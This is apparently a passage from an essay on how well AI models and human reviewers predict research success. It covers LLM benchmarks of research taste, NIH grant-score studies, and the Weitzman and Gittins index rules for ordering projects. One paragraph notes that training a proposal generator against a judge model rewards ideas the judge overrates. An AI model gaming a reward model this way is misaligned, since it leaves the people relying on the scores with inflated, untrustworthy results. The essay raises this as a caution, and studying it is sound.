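Baig and colleagues had AI models judge the 92 pairs side by side and also score each proposal separately, to two decimal places. Anthropic's Fable 5 was the best of 19 models at the side-by-side task, with 60 percent, and got 58 percent when it scored proposals separately. That difference of about two pairs is almost nothing, but 60 percent is only ten points above chance, so there was little room for a drop. The other models ranged from 41 to 59 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points each, so most of them were probably guessing.

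Side-by-side judging also created a problem when both proposals answered the same research question. Fable 5 was right only 31 percent of the time on these pairs when it could see the question, compared with 69 percent on pairs with different questions. The instructions said not to worry about how well a proposal answered its question. But in their written justifications, five leading models, including Fable 5, based their choice on this in 42 percent of the same-question comparisons and only 5 percent of the others. Hiding the question raised the five models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the sizes of these effects are rough. Still, models seem to have judged a proposal by one standard when its rival answered the same question and by another when it didn't, which independent scoring is supposed to prevent.

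The order of the options can also sway models. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals moved one model's stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Fable 5's moved by only about 4 points, no more than when it answered the same question twice.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested eight models on side-by-side choices. For each of 19 recent machine learning papers, the models received the project's goal, the hypotheses already tested and the main results. They then chose between two next steps, one recommended by the project's own researchers and the other taken from a similar paper. Each model made each of the 80 choices twice, once with the options in each order.

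Depending on the model, between 12.5 and 28.7 percent of choices changed when the two options were shown in the opposite order. A judge who gave each option a fixed score and picked the higher one would never change their choice, except perhaps when the scores were tied. A model that answered at random would change its choice half the time, so the models' choices did depend on the options themselves, but in a fair number of cases position outweighed this.

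The models chose the authors' direction in both orders in 45.0 to 67.5 percent of cases, and the alternative in both orders in 15.0 to 36.2 percent. Trehan and Chopra do not call the first figure accuracy, because the alternative could have been the better idea. A program that picked the option whose wording was closer to the project description would have chosen the authors' direction 80 percent of the time, more often than any of the models.

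Some of the stable disagreements look like reasonable differences of opinion. One project had trained a model to propose research ideas and run them. More than 90 percent of the ideas ran successfully, but the best ideas got no better and the model drifted toward simple ones. Claude Opus 4.5 judged from the 90 percent success rate that running ideas was a solved problem, and favored changing the training objective. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B noted that complicated ideas failed more often, and favored fixing that first, as the authors did.

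In a small human pilot, ten people, most with a bachelor's degree and a few years of experience, answered some or all of 23 of the questions. They picked the authors' direction in 58 of 95 answers, or 61 percent. Each person saw the options in only one order, so there is no way to tell how many of their choices would have changed in a different order.

### Noise or taste

How to handle disagreement depends on its cause. If it is noise, a team can reduce it by averaging reviewers' scores. By the standard formula for combining raters, if one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, the average of 16 reviewers has a reliability of 0.8. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.4, 6 are enough to reach 0.8. If judges want different things, the average may not match any judge's taste. *Registered report protocol*, a plan for studying disagreement among grant reviewers, adds that some disagreement is welcome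 because reviewers bring different expertise and none can have a complete overview of a field.

The recorded discussions from TASTE contain both kinds of disagreement. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 6 percent, both found it confusing; and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A short conversation can resolve most of these. Experiments could in principle settle another 23 percent, which came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. But in 21 percent, the researchers weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which is the sort of disagreement Kuhn thought no shared formula could remove.

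In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure how much of a researcher's judgment is personal. They collected 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 research requests, and two PhD students rated all of them from −2 to 2. Three AI models also rated the ideas. The team then trained a separate scorer for each student and each AI model. Each scorer is a language model that reads one request and one idea and produces a number. They used 80 requests kept out of training to test how often each scorer ranked two ideas for the same request in the same order as a given student.

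| Whose ratings | Student's own scorer | Other student's scorer | Scorers trained on AI models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
| Student 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

If the students disagreed only through noise, one student's scorer should predict the other student's judgments about as well as that student's own scorer does. If taste were entirely personal, it should be right only about 50 percent of the time. The results are much closer to the first case. Each student's own scorer did better than the other's by only 1.9 points for one student and 5.3 for the other. Even these gaps may be overstated, because Gu and colleagues chose the final version of each scorer partly by how well it did on these same 80 requests.

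So two students can share most of their taste, at least over a wide range of ideas. The range probably helped them agree, for the same reason that it helps grant reviewers. The ideas came from five models of very different ability, and some of the students' agreement may have been about which ideas came from a weak model. The AI raters' preferences were clearly less like the students', but the comparison isn't exact because the AI raters' scorers also read a literature review that the students' scorers didn't get.

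The scorers are also the best evidence here for independent scoring. The students rated ideas with several candidates in view, but their scorers read one idea at a time and still recovered 77 to 80 percent of the students' orderings.

The other 20 to 23 percent could be noise in the students' ratings, patterns the scorers failed to learn, or preferences that depended on the other candidates. Separating these would require measuring the consistency of one reviewer's scores over time, which *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* calls test-retest reliability. If students rated the same ideas again a month later and reversed a fifth of their orderings, the scorers would be about as good as any scorer could be. Gu and colleagues report no second round of ratings.

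## Checking scores against how the research turned out

Testing whether a judge's score predicts anything requires recording the score before the work begins and comparing it with what the work produced. Funders have done this on the largest scale because they keep scores for decades and can count the papers each grant led to.

### Grant scores and later output

The NIH turns its panels' scores into percentiles, so an application at the 5th percentile scored better than 95 percent of those the same panel reviewed that year. In 2015 two economists compared the percentiles of more than 130,000 grants, awarded between 1980 and 2008, with the papers and citations that followed. Among grants from the same panel and year, a percentile about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) predicted 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer papers, after adjusting for each applicant's publications,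 earlier grants, experience and institution. The citation gap was 20 percent before those adjustments, so most of the scores' ability to predict citations came from something other than the applicant's record.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) used the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, percentiles explained less than 1 percent of the variation in citations. If you draw one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better percentile only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect percentile of zero, 334 produced no citations.

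These findings are compatible. The average grant in the full data collected 291 citations, so 15 percent is about 43 citations. But the standard deviation was 574, so a typical difference in score went with less than a tenth of a typical difference in citations. Fang and colleagues' figure is equivalent to a correlation of 0.09. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of variation explained.) The economists asked whether panels know anything about which projects will do well, while Fang and colleagues asked whether panels know enough to choose among good applications.

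Both analyses leave out the applications that the NIH rejected. The economists did this on purpose, because a grant pays for research and funded applicants would therefore publish more than rejected ones even if the panels had chosen at random. But without the rejected applications, nobody can tell whether the panels turned down better projects than they funded.

Leaving out lower-scoring applications also lowers the correlation, just as a narrow range of quality lowers reviewers' reliability. If scores correlated with results at 0.3 across all applications, and both followed a bell curve, the correlation among the top fifth of applications would be only about 0.15. By the same calculation, Fang and colleagues' 0.09 would correspond to about 0.19 across all applications. This correction is rough because citations are far from a bell curve (the mean is more than twice the median). It also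 doesn't help a funder who has already rejected the bottom four-fifths and has to choose among the rest.

The NIH doesn't fund strictly by score, either. Fang and colleagues cite a government report that found 13 percent of these grants in 2003–2007 went to applications that had missed the cutoff. If officials chose the ones with unusual promise, the scores will look less accurate than they were. But the NIH tends to fund such applications late and often cuts their budgets, which lowers their output and makes the scores look more accurate. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers only identify the top 20 percent of applications and that the NIH then choose among them by lottery. The lottery would also allow a cleaner test of the scores within that group, because the scores would no longer affect who got the money.

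### Predicting citations from a description

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* also uses citations as the measure of success, but its judge is a language model. The study built 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. The two papers in a pair came from the same subfield and about the same time, and one had clearly more citations. About 83 percent of the pairs were in physics. The model, called Scientific Judge, reads both titles and abstracts, reasons in writing, and predicts which paper has more citations. It gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so training doesn't require anyone to explain why a paper did well. Training makes the kinds of reasoning that earned rewards more likely.

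The 30-billion-parameter version was right on 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended, it was right on 83.1 percent. An answer counted only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders, so flipping a coin each time would score 25 percent. Training on citations also helped the model predict other measures of success. It picked the machine learning submission with the better peer reviews 88.5 percent of the time, though those pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions.

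*TastyBench* got a much worse result from models with no special training. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on using reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve language models' reasoning, based on how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. A model summarized each abstract in a paragraph that described the approach but left out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the paragraphs two at a time, and each model's choices were converted into an Elo ranking. All three models were bad at predicting the true order, even when told that only citation speed mattered. Using summaries of 300 to 400 words for 25 of the papers didn't help much.

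Scientific Judge's training can't explain most of this difference, because GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the same 1,000 pairs without such training. The tests themselves were very different.

Probably the most important difference is that the abstract of a finished paper usually reveals the result, which a proposal can't do. If one abstract reports that a method halves the error rate and the other reports a modest gain, a reader needs little foresight to guess which paper people will cite more. In TastyBench, when Gemini 2.5 Pro got the full introduction and methods section of each paper, which often discuss the findings, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking.

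Scientific Judge also had easier pairs. In its main test, the more-cited paper in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. TastyBench included close pairs, and all its papers were on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, so none were complete failures that would have been easy to spot. With only 38 papers, its margin of error for the correlation is about 0.3 either way, so it could also have missed a modest correlation.

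TastyBench raises the concern that citation rates partly measure the authors' prestige and how much computing power they had. A model that never sees the names may still recognize a well-known group's work or prefer fashionable topics. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* checks for this with 541 pairs in which both papers are linked to the same computer scientist, and 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points on these pairs, so the model had learned more than a preference for famous people and popular subjects. But the pairs still used abstracts of finished papers, so they don't show that the model could have chosen between the projects before the research was done.

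### Predicting which method works

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, avoided both problems by removing the results from the descriptions and measuring success directly. Each test question gives a goal and describes two AI methods for reaching it. The methods were compared on at least three standard tests, and the judge has to say which did better on most of them. In every pair, at least one method was published after the model's training data ended.

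Before training on this task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right in both orders on about half of the pairs. Wen and colleagues then trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool that finds and summarizes older papers. This system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 pairs.

Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs to 25 experts in language processing, with five experts on each pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs, which is no better than guessing, while the system was right on 29. The system's lead of seven pairs could be partly luck. The experts' result is still striking, because most had published on the topic they were judging. They report that each expert agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of consensus, because an expert's own vote counts toward the majority, and five people flipping coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time.

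Researchers mostly publish a new method when it beats the old ones, so a model could often be right about published methods just by picking the newer or more elaborate one. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy barely depended on whether the newer method had won. They also tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a model, such as preferring more specialized ideas. Accuracy averaged 81 percent where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69 percent where it gave the wrong one. So the system may rely somewhat on such features, but it is usually right even when they point to the wrong answer.

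The hardest test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each consisting of a new idea and the standard method it was meant to beat. The system was right on 21 of them, or 64 percent. The margin of error was about 16 points, so this result doesn't rule out guessing.

Two follow-ups from 2026 help show how far this ability extends. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model (8 billion parameters) on pairs of methods from public leaderboards in language processing. Again, an answer counted as correct only if the model was right with the pair presented in both orders.

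| Test | Small trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All language-processing pairs | 77.1% | 61.1% |
| Results about one standard deviation apart | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Results about two standard deviations apart | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| Pairs from other fields | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The small trained model did worse when the two results were closer together. Its advantage over GPT-5 disappeared outside language processing. Pairs from other fields were harder partly because they included very close results, but the comparison with GPT-5 suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to language processing.

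In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models score ideas one at a time. Three AI models wrote 288 ideas for changing programs that solve eight machine learning tasks, and then carried them out. Five models predicted the program's new score from the idea, the existing program and the code for the change. The best predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49 percent of the variation in results, a correlation of 0.70. In 82 percent of cases, the model also correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt.

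This supports independent scoring, but the ideas were unusually easy to tell apart because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of them to make the program worse, so that they would have failures to study. Among real proposals, which are all meant to improve something, the differences would be smaller and a judge would probably do less well, just as grant scores predict less among the best applications. Opus 5.5's accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. It explained 94 percent of the variation on a task about detecting toxic comments but 39 percent on one about identifying dog breeds. For the dog-breed task, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights as a change that ought to hurt. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop in performance, but the program got much better.

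### Ideas rated before and after someone tried them

None of these tests compares a proposal's rating with how the finished project turned out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) made that comparison in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. Researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Expert reviewers had rated each idea from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues then assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying one out and writing a short paper. New reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

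| | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas but ended up lower on every measure. Their final deficit could be chance, but the difference in how far the two groups' scores fell almost certainly isn't. The correlations are more relevant to choosing projects. Reviewers predicted the human ideas' average effectiveness to within 0.05 points, but their ratings gave almost no indication of which of those ideas would work.

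The true correlations may not be zero. With about 20 ideas in each group, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily have been measured as zero. Noise in the reviews also lowers the measured correlations. If the average rating has a reliability of 0.4 both before and after, a true correlation of 0.5 would be measured as 0.2.

Changes made by the people carrying out the ideas don't seem to explain the gap. They made about three changes per project, all to details such as the choice of dataset. The most serious change was replacing planned human evaluations with automatic ones, which happened in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues excluded those six, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

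Reviewers' comments suggest a simpler explanation. They often took success for granted when judging proposals. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," one wrote about an AI idea, before adding that the method might not work at all. Once there were results, nearly all reviewers took them into account. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

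The way the AI ideas were produced may have further inflated their first ratings. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which revisits the experiment, describes a system that generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Such a tournament selects ideas that look good on paper. If the same features raise scores from both the ranking model and human reviewers, the reviewers' first ratings would be too high.

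### What a weak score is worth

Even a poor score can be useful if there are many proposals to choose from. Measure both scores and true quality in standard deviations from their averages, and suppose that they follow a joint bell curve with correlation *r*. A proposal with a score of *s* then has an expected quality of *r* × *s*. If a team scores *N* proposals and takes the highest, that score will on average be the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The expected quality of the team's choice is therefore

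*r* × (expected maximum of *N* draws).

With *r* at 0.3, this is 0.46 standard deviations above average for 10 proposals and 0.75 for 100.

| Correlation | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (roughly, NIH scores among the top fifth) | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 (Opus 5.5 on mixed ideas) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 1.76 |

A judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with project value would pick the better of two random proposals only 60 percent of the time, but it can be more useful for choosing among many. Suppose the value of the three researchers' possible projects has a standard deviation of 20 processor hours. Choosing the best-scored of 10 would gain them about 9 hours over choosing at random, and choosing the best-scored of 100 would gain about 15. That is well worth having if a model can write and score the proposals in a few minutes.

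Improving the judge usually helps more than adding proposals. Doubling the correlation to 0.6 doubles the gain from choosing among 10 proposals. The team would need nearly 600 proposals to get the same gain with the old judge.

The formula also gives the expected gap between a winning proposal's score and its quality. The winner of 100 proposals has a score 2.5 standard deviations above average, but with a correlation of 0.3 its expected quality is only 0.75 above, and the rest of its lead is error. A team that takes winning scores at face value will keep seeing its projects fall short of expectations, even if it is choosing as well as it can.

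This assumes that the proposals are separate draws from one pool and that *r* is the correlation with what the team really wants. A judge's scores may predict citations very well but correlate much less with scientific value.

The score also has to distinguish among the good proposals. Suppose a judge can only sort proposals into a sound half and a flawed half, and the correlation between this verdict and quality is 0.3. The team can do no better than pick at random from the half marked sound. Its expected gain over the average proposal is 0.3 standard deviations, whether it has 10 proposals or 1,000. Fang and colleagues describe a somewhat similar pattern in grant panels, which they say can recognize seriously flawed applications but are poor at ranking the good ones.

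### When proposals share an error

So far, the judge's error on each proposal has been independent of the others. If a judge makes the same error on every proposal, such as adding a point to all of them, the ranking doesn't change. When part of the error is shared in this way, ranking is easier than the formula suggests. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality across many lists of proposals, but half of the variance of the errors comes from being too generous or too harsh about a whole list. Within any one list, the correlation is about 0.41, and the top-scored proposal of 10 is on average 0.63 standard deviations above the mean in quality, instead of 0.46. The shared error does harm when the team compares the winner with something the judge didn't score, such as finishing the duplicates project or saving the processor time. An over-generous judge would then lead the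 team to start new projects that it shouldn't.

Similar proposals are a different problem, because their quality is similar too. If 100 proposals are really 10 ideas, each worded in 10 slightly different ways, and all the wordings of an idea get about the same score, the team is choosing from 10 and gains 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.75. This is a real risk when the proposals come from a single model, which can easily produce a hundred variations.

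Rating errors do the most harm when they favor one group of proposals over another. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers rated the AI ideas 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas, but the finished AI projects scored 0.6 points lower than the human ones. Anyone who pooled the ideas and took the highest rated would have chosen mostly from the weaker group. Adding more proposals of both kinds wouldn't have solved this, because most of the top-rated ideas would still have been AI ideas.

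Training a model to produce ideas the judge prefers could create such a group deliberately. A small version of Scientific Judge was used to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes follow-ups to existing papers and is rewarded when the judge prefers an idea to the model's other attempts. This training rewards ideas the judge overrates as much as ideas it rates correctly, so a correlation measured on ordinary papers may not hold for the new ideas. Three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter version's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5 percent of the time, but nobody has carried out the ideas.

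## When taking the highest separate score is the best policy

So far, a score has been a forecast of how well a project will turn out. A team that can run several projects one after another needs a slightly different score, because it has to decide which to try first and when to stop looking. For some such problems, there is a proof that separate scores lead to the best possible decisions, although the right score usually isn't the project's expected value.

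### Weitzman's rule for a single prize

The economist Martin Weitzman solved one such problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. The searcher knows what each box costs to open and how likely it is to hold a prize of any given size. They open the boxes one at a time, in any order, and can stop whenever they like, but they keep only the best prize they find. A company is in this position if it could develop several technologies for making the same product but would use only one.

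Weitzman gives each box a score z, which he calls its reservation price. If c is the cost of opening the box and X is the uncertain prize, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting that amount as zero when the prize is smaller than z. So if you already had a prize worth z, you wouldn't care whether you paid to open the box. The best policy is to keep opening the closed box with the highest z until the best prize so far is worth more than the z of every closed box.

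Suppose project A costs 1 and pays 10 with probability 0.3 (and otherwise nothing), while project B costs 1 and always pays 4. For A, 0.3 × (10 − z) = 1, so z is 6.67. For B, 4 − z = 1, so z is 3. B has the higher expected value after costs, 3 against 2, and a team that could run only one project should choose it. But a team that can run both should start with A:

- Starting with A costs 1. With probability 0.3 the team gets 10 and stops, and otherwise it pays another 1 for B and gets 4. On average it earns −1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1.
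- Starting with B costs 1 and brings in 4. That is less than A's score of 6.67, so the team should go on to A, and on average it earns −2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8.

The team gets the same prize in either order, 10 if A works and 4 if it doesn't. But if it starts with A, there is a 30 percent chance it never has to pay for B.

In Weitzman's own example, the project that should go first looks worse by almost every ordinary standard. A company can develop a technology called alpha, which costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Or it can develop omega, which costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10 percent interest per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. Weitzman expected most economists and engineers to start with alpha. But starting with omega is worth 56.3 and starting with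 alpha 55.9. (With a version of the equation that allows for interest, z comes to about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.)

Long shots do well under this rule because z doesn't depend on how bad the prizes below it are, as long as their total probability stays the same. The only reason to open a box now rather than later is that it might contain something good enough to end the search. If two projects each either succeed or fail, and have the same expected value after costs, the one less likely to succeed should go first, so a reviewer who marked it down for being risky would put them in the wrong order.

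For a project that yields R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the equation simplifies to z = R − c/p. The three researchers from the earlier example could use this if they needed only one solid result and could buy more processor time. This leaves out the weighting project, because its outcome depends on the same program as the reordering project's. If a success is worth 60 hours, reordering has a z of 60 − 20/0.5 = 20. The preference project has a z of 60 − 20/0.4 = 10, and so does the half-finished duplicates project, at 60 − 10/0.2. The team should therefore begin with reordering, and if that fails, the order of the other two doesn't matter. The earlier crude score put the preference project ahead of the duplicates project by 4 to 2. The preference project is worth more on its own, but the duplicates project needs only half as many hours to give an answer.

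Choosing the project that would most improve on the best result so far, on average, can do worse than choosing the one with the highest z score. In an example from Scully and Terenin, you already have a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 half the time, the second contains 18 a fifth of the time, and otherwise they are empty. After costs, opening the first box improves your position by 1 on average, and opening the second improves it by only 0.6. But their z scores are 12 and 13, and you do slightly better by starting with the second box, with an expected 11.4 instead of 11.3. The loss is small here, but Scully and Terenin note that it can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

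### Paying in stages

Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything in it at once. He noted that his model left out "pay-as-you-go research", in which a team can back out of a project that starts to look bad, and he thought this would be very hard to model well. Scully and Terenin show that the same kind of score works for a box that opens in two stages, where a first payment reveals a clue and a second reveals the prize.

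The option to stop a study early can raise its z considerably. Suppose a study costs 5 and pays 20 with probability 0.3. If the team must commit the whole cost upfront, z is 20 − 5/0.3, or 3.3. Now suppose the team can spend 1 of the 5 on a pilot. Half the time the pilot fails and the study is hopeless. Otherwise, the remaining work costs 4 and has a 60 percent chance of success. The full cost and the overall chance of success are the same as before, but z is now 10. A team that already had a prize of 10 would continue after a good pilot and gain 0.6 × (20 − 10) − 4 = 2 on average. Because the pilot succeeds half the time, the expected gain before the pilot is 1, which exactly covers its cost. After a good pilot, z rises to 13.3.

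A judge who scores a proposal only as a whole will therefore underrate projects that can fail early and cheaply. This is a reason to describe in the proposal when and how the team would find out that the idea doesn't work.

### The Gittins index

Most research projects have many stages, and some pay off along the way. The statistician John Gittins found the right score for projects like these in the 1970s. The problem is called the multi-armed bandit, after slot machines. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* includes among its applications how researchers should divide their time between their favorite open problems. The problem had a reputation for being hopeless, and Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story of a distinguished colleague who, when asked what he would say if he heard it had been solved, replied that it was not the sort of problem that can be solved.

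In each period, the team picks one project to work on. The project pays a reward that depends on its current state, and then its state changes, partly by chance. A reward that arrives one period later counts for only β times as much, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1. (You could think of a β of 0.9 as a 10 percent chance each period that the laboratory closes.) The Gittins index of a project in state x is

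G(x) = sup over τ ≥ 1 of E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1)r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

Here r₀ is the reward from the next period of work, r₁ the reward from the one after that, and so on. τ is a stopping time, a rule for when to quit that uses only what the team knows at that point. The top of the fraction is the expected discounted reward until the team quits, and the bottom is the expected discounted time. "Sup" means the index uses the quitting rule with the largest ratio, or the limit if no single rule is best. So the index is the best average rate of reward the team can get from the project by choosing when to quit.

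Gittins's theorem says that the team maximizes its expected total discounted reward if it always works on the project with the highest index.

Suppose β is 0.9. A sure project pays 1 every period, so its index is 1. A risky project pays 4 every period forever with probability 0.2, and otherwise pays nothing. The first period of work shows which. The best quitting rule is to continue forever after a success and quit after a failure. Getting 4 forever is worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so the expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 40 = 8. Working forever takes 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted periods, so the expected discounted time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The risky project's index is therefore 8/2.8, or about 2.86.

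The team should therefore try the risky project first. If it works, its index rises to 4 and the team stays with it. If it fails, its index drops to 0 and the team moves to the sure project. This plan is worth 8 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 15.2, compared with 10 for the sure project alone. A team that planned to stick with the risky project whatever happened would expect only 0.8 per period from it, so it would never try the project.

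The index depends heavily on how patient the team is. With a β of 0.5, the risky project's index is 1.33, but with a β of 0.99 it is 3.85, almost as high as if the project were certain to work. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves more generally that when a very patient decision-maker is unsure of an option's average reward, the Gittins index is close to the highest plausible value of that average.

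This also means that a project can score higher because less is known about it. Weber compares two drugs, with β at 0.9. One has worked in 2 of 5 patients and the other in 6 of 13. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the estimated chances that they will work next time are 43 and 47 percent. The doctor should still use the first drug next, because it has been tested on fewer patients and could still turn out to be much better than it looks.

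### Why the rule works

Weber's *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992) has an intuitive proof of the theorem, and Singla's *Gittins' Index Theorem* (2022) gives a short version of it.

Suppose a gambler pays a casino a fee for each period of work on a project, keeps the rewards, and can quit at any time. The Gittins index equals the *fair charge*, which is the highest fee at which the gambler can still expect to break even. For the risky project, a fee of 2.86 over 2.8 discounted periods comes to 8, which is what the gambler expects to earn.

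If the work goes badly, the project's index falls below the fee and the gambler wants to quit. The casino then lowers the fee to the new index, which makes it just worthwhile to stay. It never raises the fee when the index goes up, so the fee is always the lowest index the project has had so far.

Singla uses a project whose rewards are known to be 1, 10, 1, 1 and 0, and sets β to one half. The first index is 4, because the first two periods bring in discounted rewards of 1 + 5 = 6 over 1.5 discounted periods. After the first period the index rises to 10, but the fee stays at 4. The gambler pays fees of 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0, and after discounting, the fees and the rewards each total 6.375.

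Now let the gambler choose between several projects, each with its own fee. The proof has three steps:

1. No way of playing can earn more in rewards, on average, than it costs in fees. The gambler breaks even by never leaving a project while its index is above its fee, and loses money on average by quitting in the middle of a good run.
2. The fees on each project never rise, and they come in the same order whenever the gambler chooses to play it. So the gambler's only real choice is how to interleave the different projects' fees. Early payments count for more, so the total is largest if the gambler always pays the highest fee available.
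3. Someone who always plays the project with the highest index does both of these things. They pay the largest possible total in fees and earn all of it back in rewards. Since nobody can earn more than they pay, nobody can earn more than this.

If Singla's project competes with a sure project that pays 3 per period, the gambler should pay a fee of 4 in each of the first two periods and 3 in every period after that. This plan is worth 7.5, while the sure project alone is worth 6. A gambler who always took the largest immediate reward would choose 3 over 1 in the first period and never get the 10.

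### One ranking, repeated

Under Gittins's rule, deciding what to start, whether to persist and when to give up are all the same decision. After each period of work, the team updates the index of its current project and continues unless another project now has a higher one. In that case it switches to the project with the highest index, which may be one it has never worked on or one it put aside a year ago. Olah recommends comparing the current project with the alternatives every year or two, but a team following this rule would do so after every result.

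The rule also makes the calculation much smaller. *Index Policies for Discounted Bandit Problems with Availability Constraints* points out that the index splits one large problem into a separate small one for each project. Ten projects with ten possible states each have ten billion combinations of states, and in general a planner would need to know what to do in every one. With the index, the planner needs only 100 numbers.

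A project's score can still depend on everything that has happened in that project. If the team needs only one result, the formula R − c/p gives the duplicates project a score of 10 using the outsider's estimate of a 20 percent chance of success, and 38 using the 45 percent estimate of the researcher who remembered the crash. The two can therefore rank the project differently even if they agree completely on how to turn a chance of success into a score.

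Scully and Terenin assume that the decision-maker already knows the probability of every outcome, but real judges of proposals can be very poor at estimating these probabilities. A rough estimate is sometimes enough. In the example with the sure and risky projects, trying the risky one first is the right choice as long as its chance of success is above 1 in 31, or about 3 percent. If the true chance were 20 percent, a judge who estimated 5 percent or 50 percent would still make the right choice. The threshold is this low because a failure takes up only one period. If the team needed ten periods to find out whether the risky project had succeeded, the chance of success would have to be above about 18 percent.

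### The conditions

The theorem needs all of the following:

1. **The projects are independent.** Work on one project reveals nothing about the others and doesn't change what they would pay.
2. **The team works on one project at a time.** Its only decision is which one, and not how to go about it.
3. **Idle projects stay as they are.** A project that nobody is working on pays nothing, and it doesn't get better or worse while it waits.
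4. **Switching is free.** The team loses no time or money when it puts a project down or picks it up again.
5. **The team discounts future rewards at a constant rate.** It adds up the discounted rewards and maximizes their average, and there is no fixed deadline. The rewards must also have some upper and lower limit.

In *Multiarmed Bandits Under General Depreciation and Commitment*, Cowan and Katehakis (2014) state the first three conditions in much the same way and describe each project as changing only according to its own history.

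The last condition has an exception. Scully and Terenin prove the same result without discounting for problems that are certain to end, and that end when one project, or some fixed number of projects, is finished. Weitzman's boxes are a special case, because the search ends when the searcher takes a prize.

The proof shows why the conditions matter. If projects were related, or changed while they were idle, a project's fees would depend on what else the gambler had done and when, so there would be no fixed sequences to interleave. If switching cost money, the interleaving that is best when switching is free might switch too often. *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I* (Niño-Mora, 2007) describes an approach that gives each project two numbers, one for continuing it and one for switching to it, but these only partly determine the best policy.

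The three researchers don't meet these conditions exactly. Reordering and weighting are related, the 40 hours are a deadline, and anyone who returns to a project after a break will probably have to relearn the code. Weitzman warned that the optimality of his rule depends on its simplifying assumptions more than people might suppose, but he still thought it would be a useful rough guide for ranking projects.

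### A score for looking for new projects

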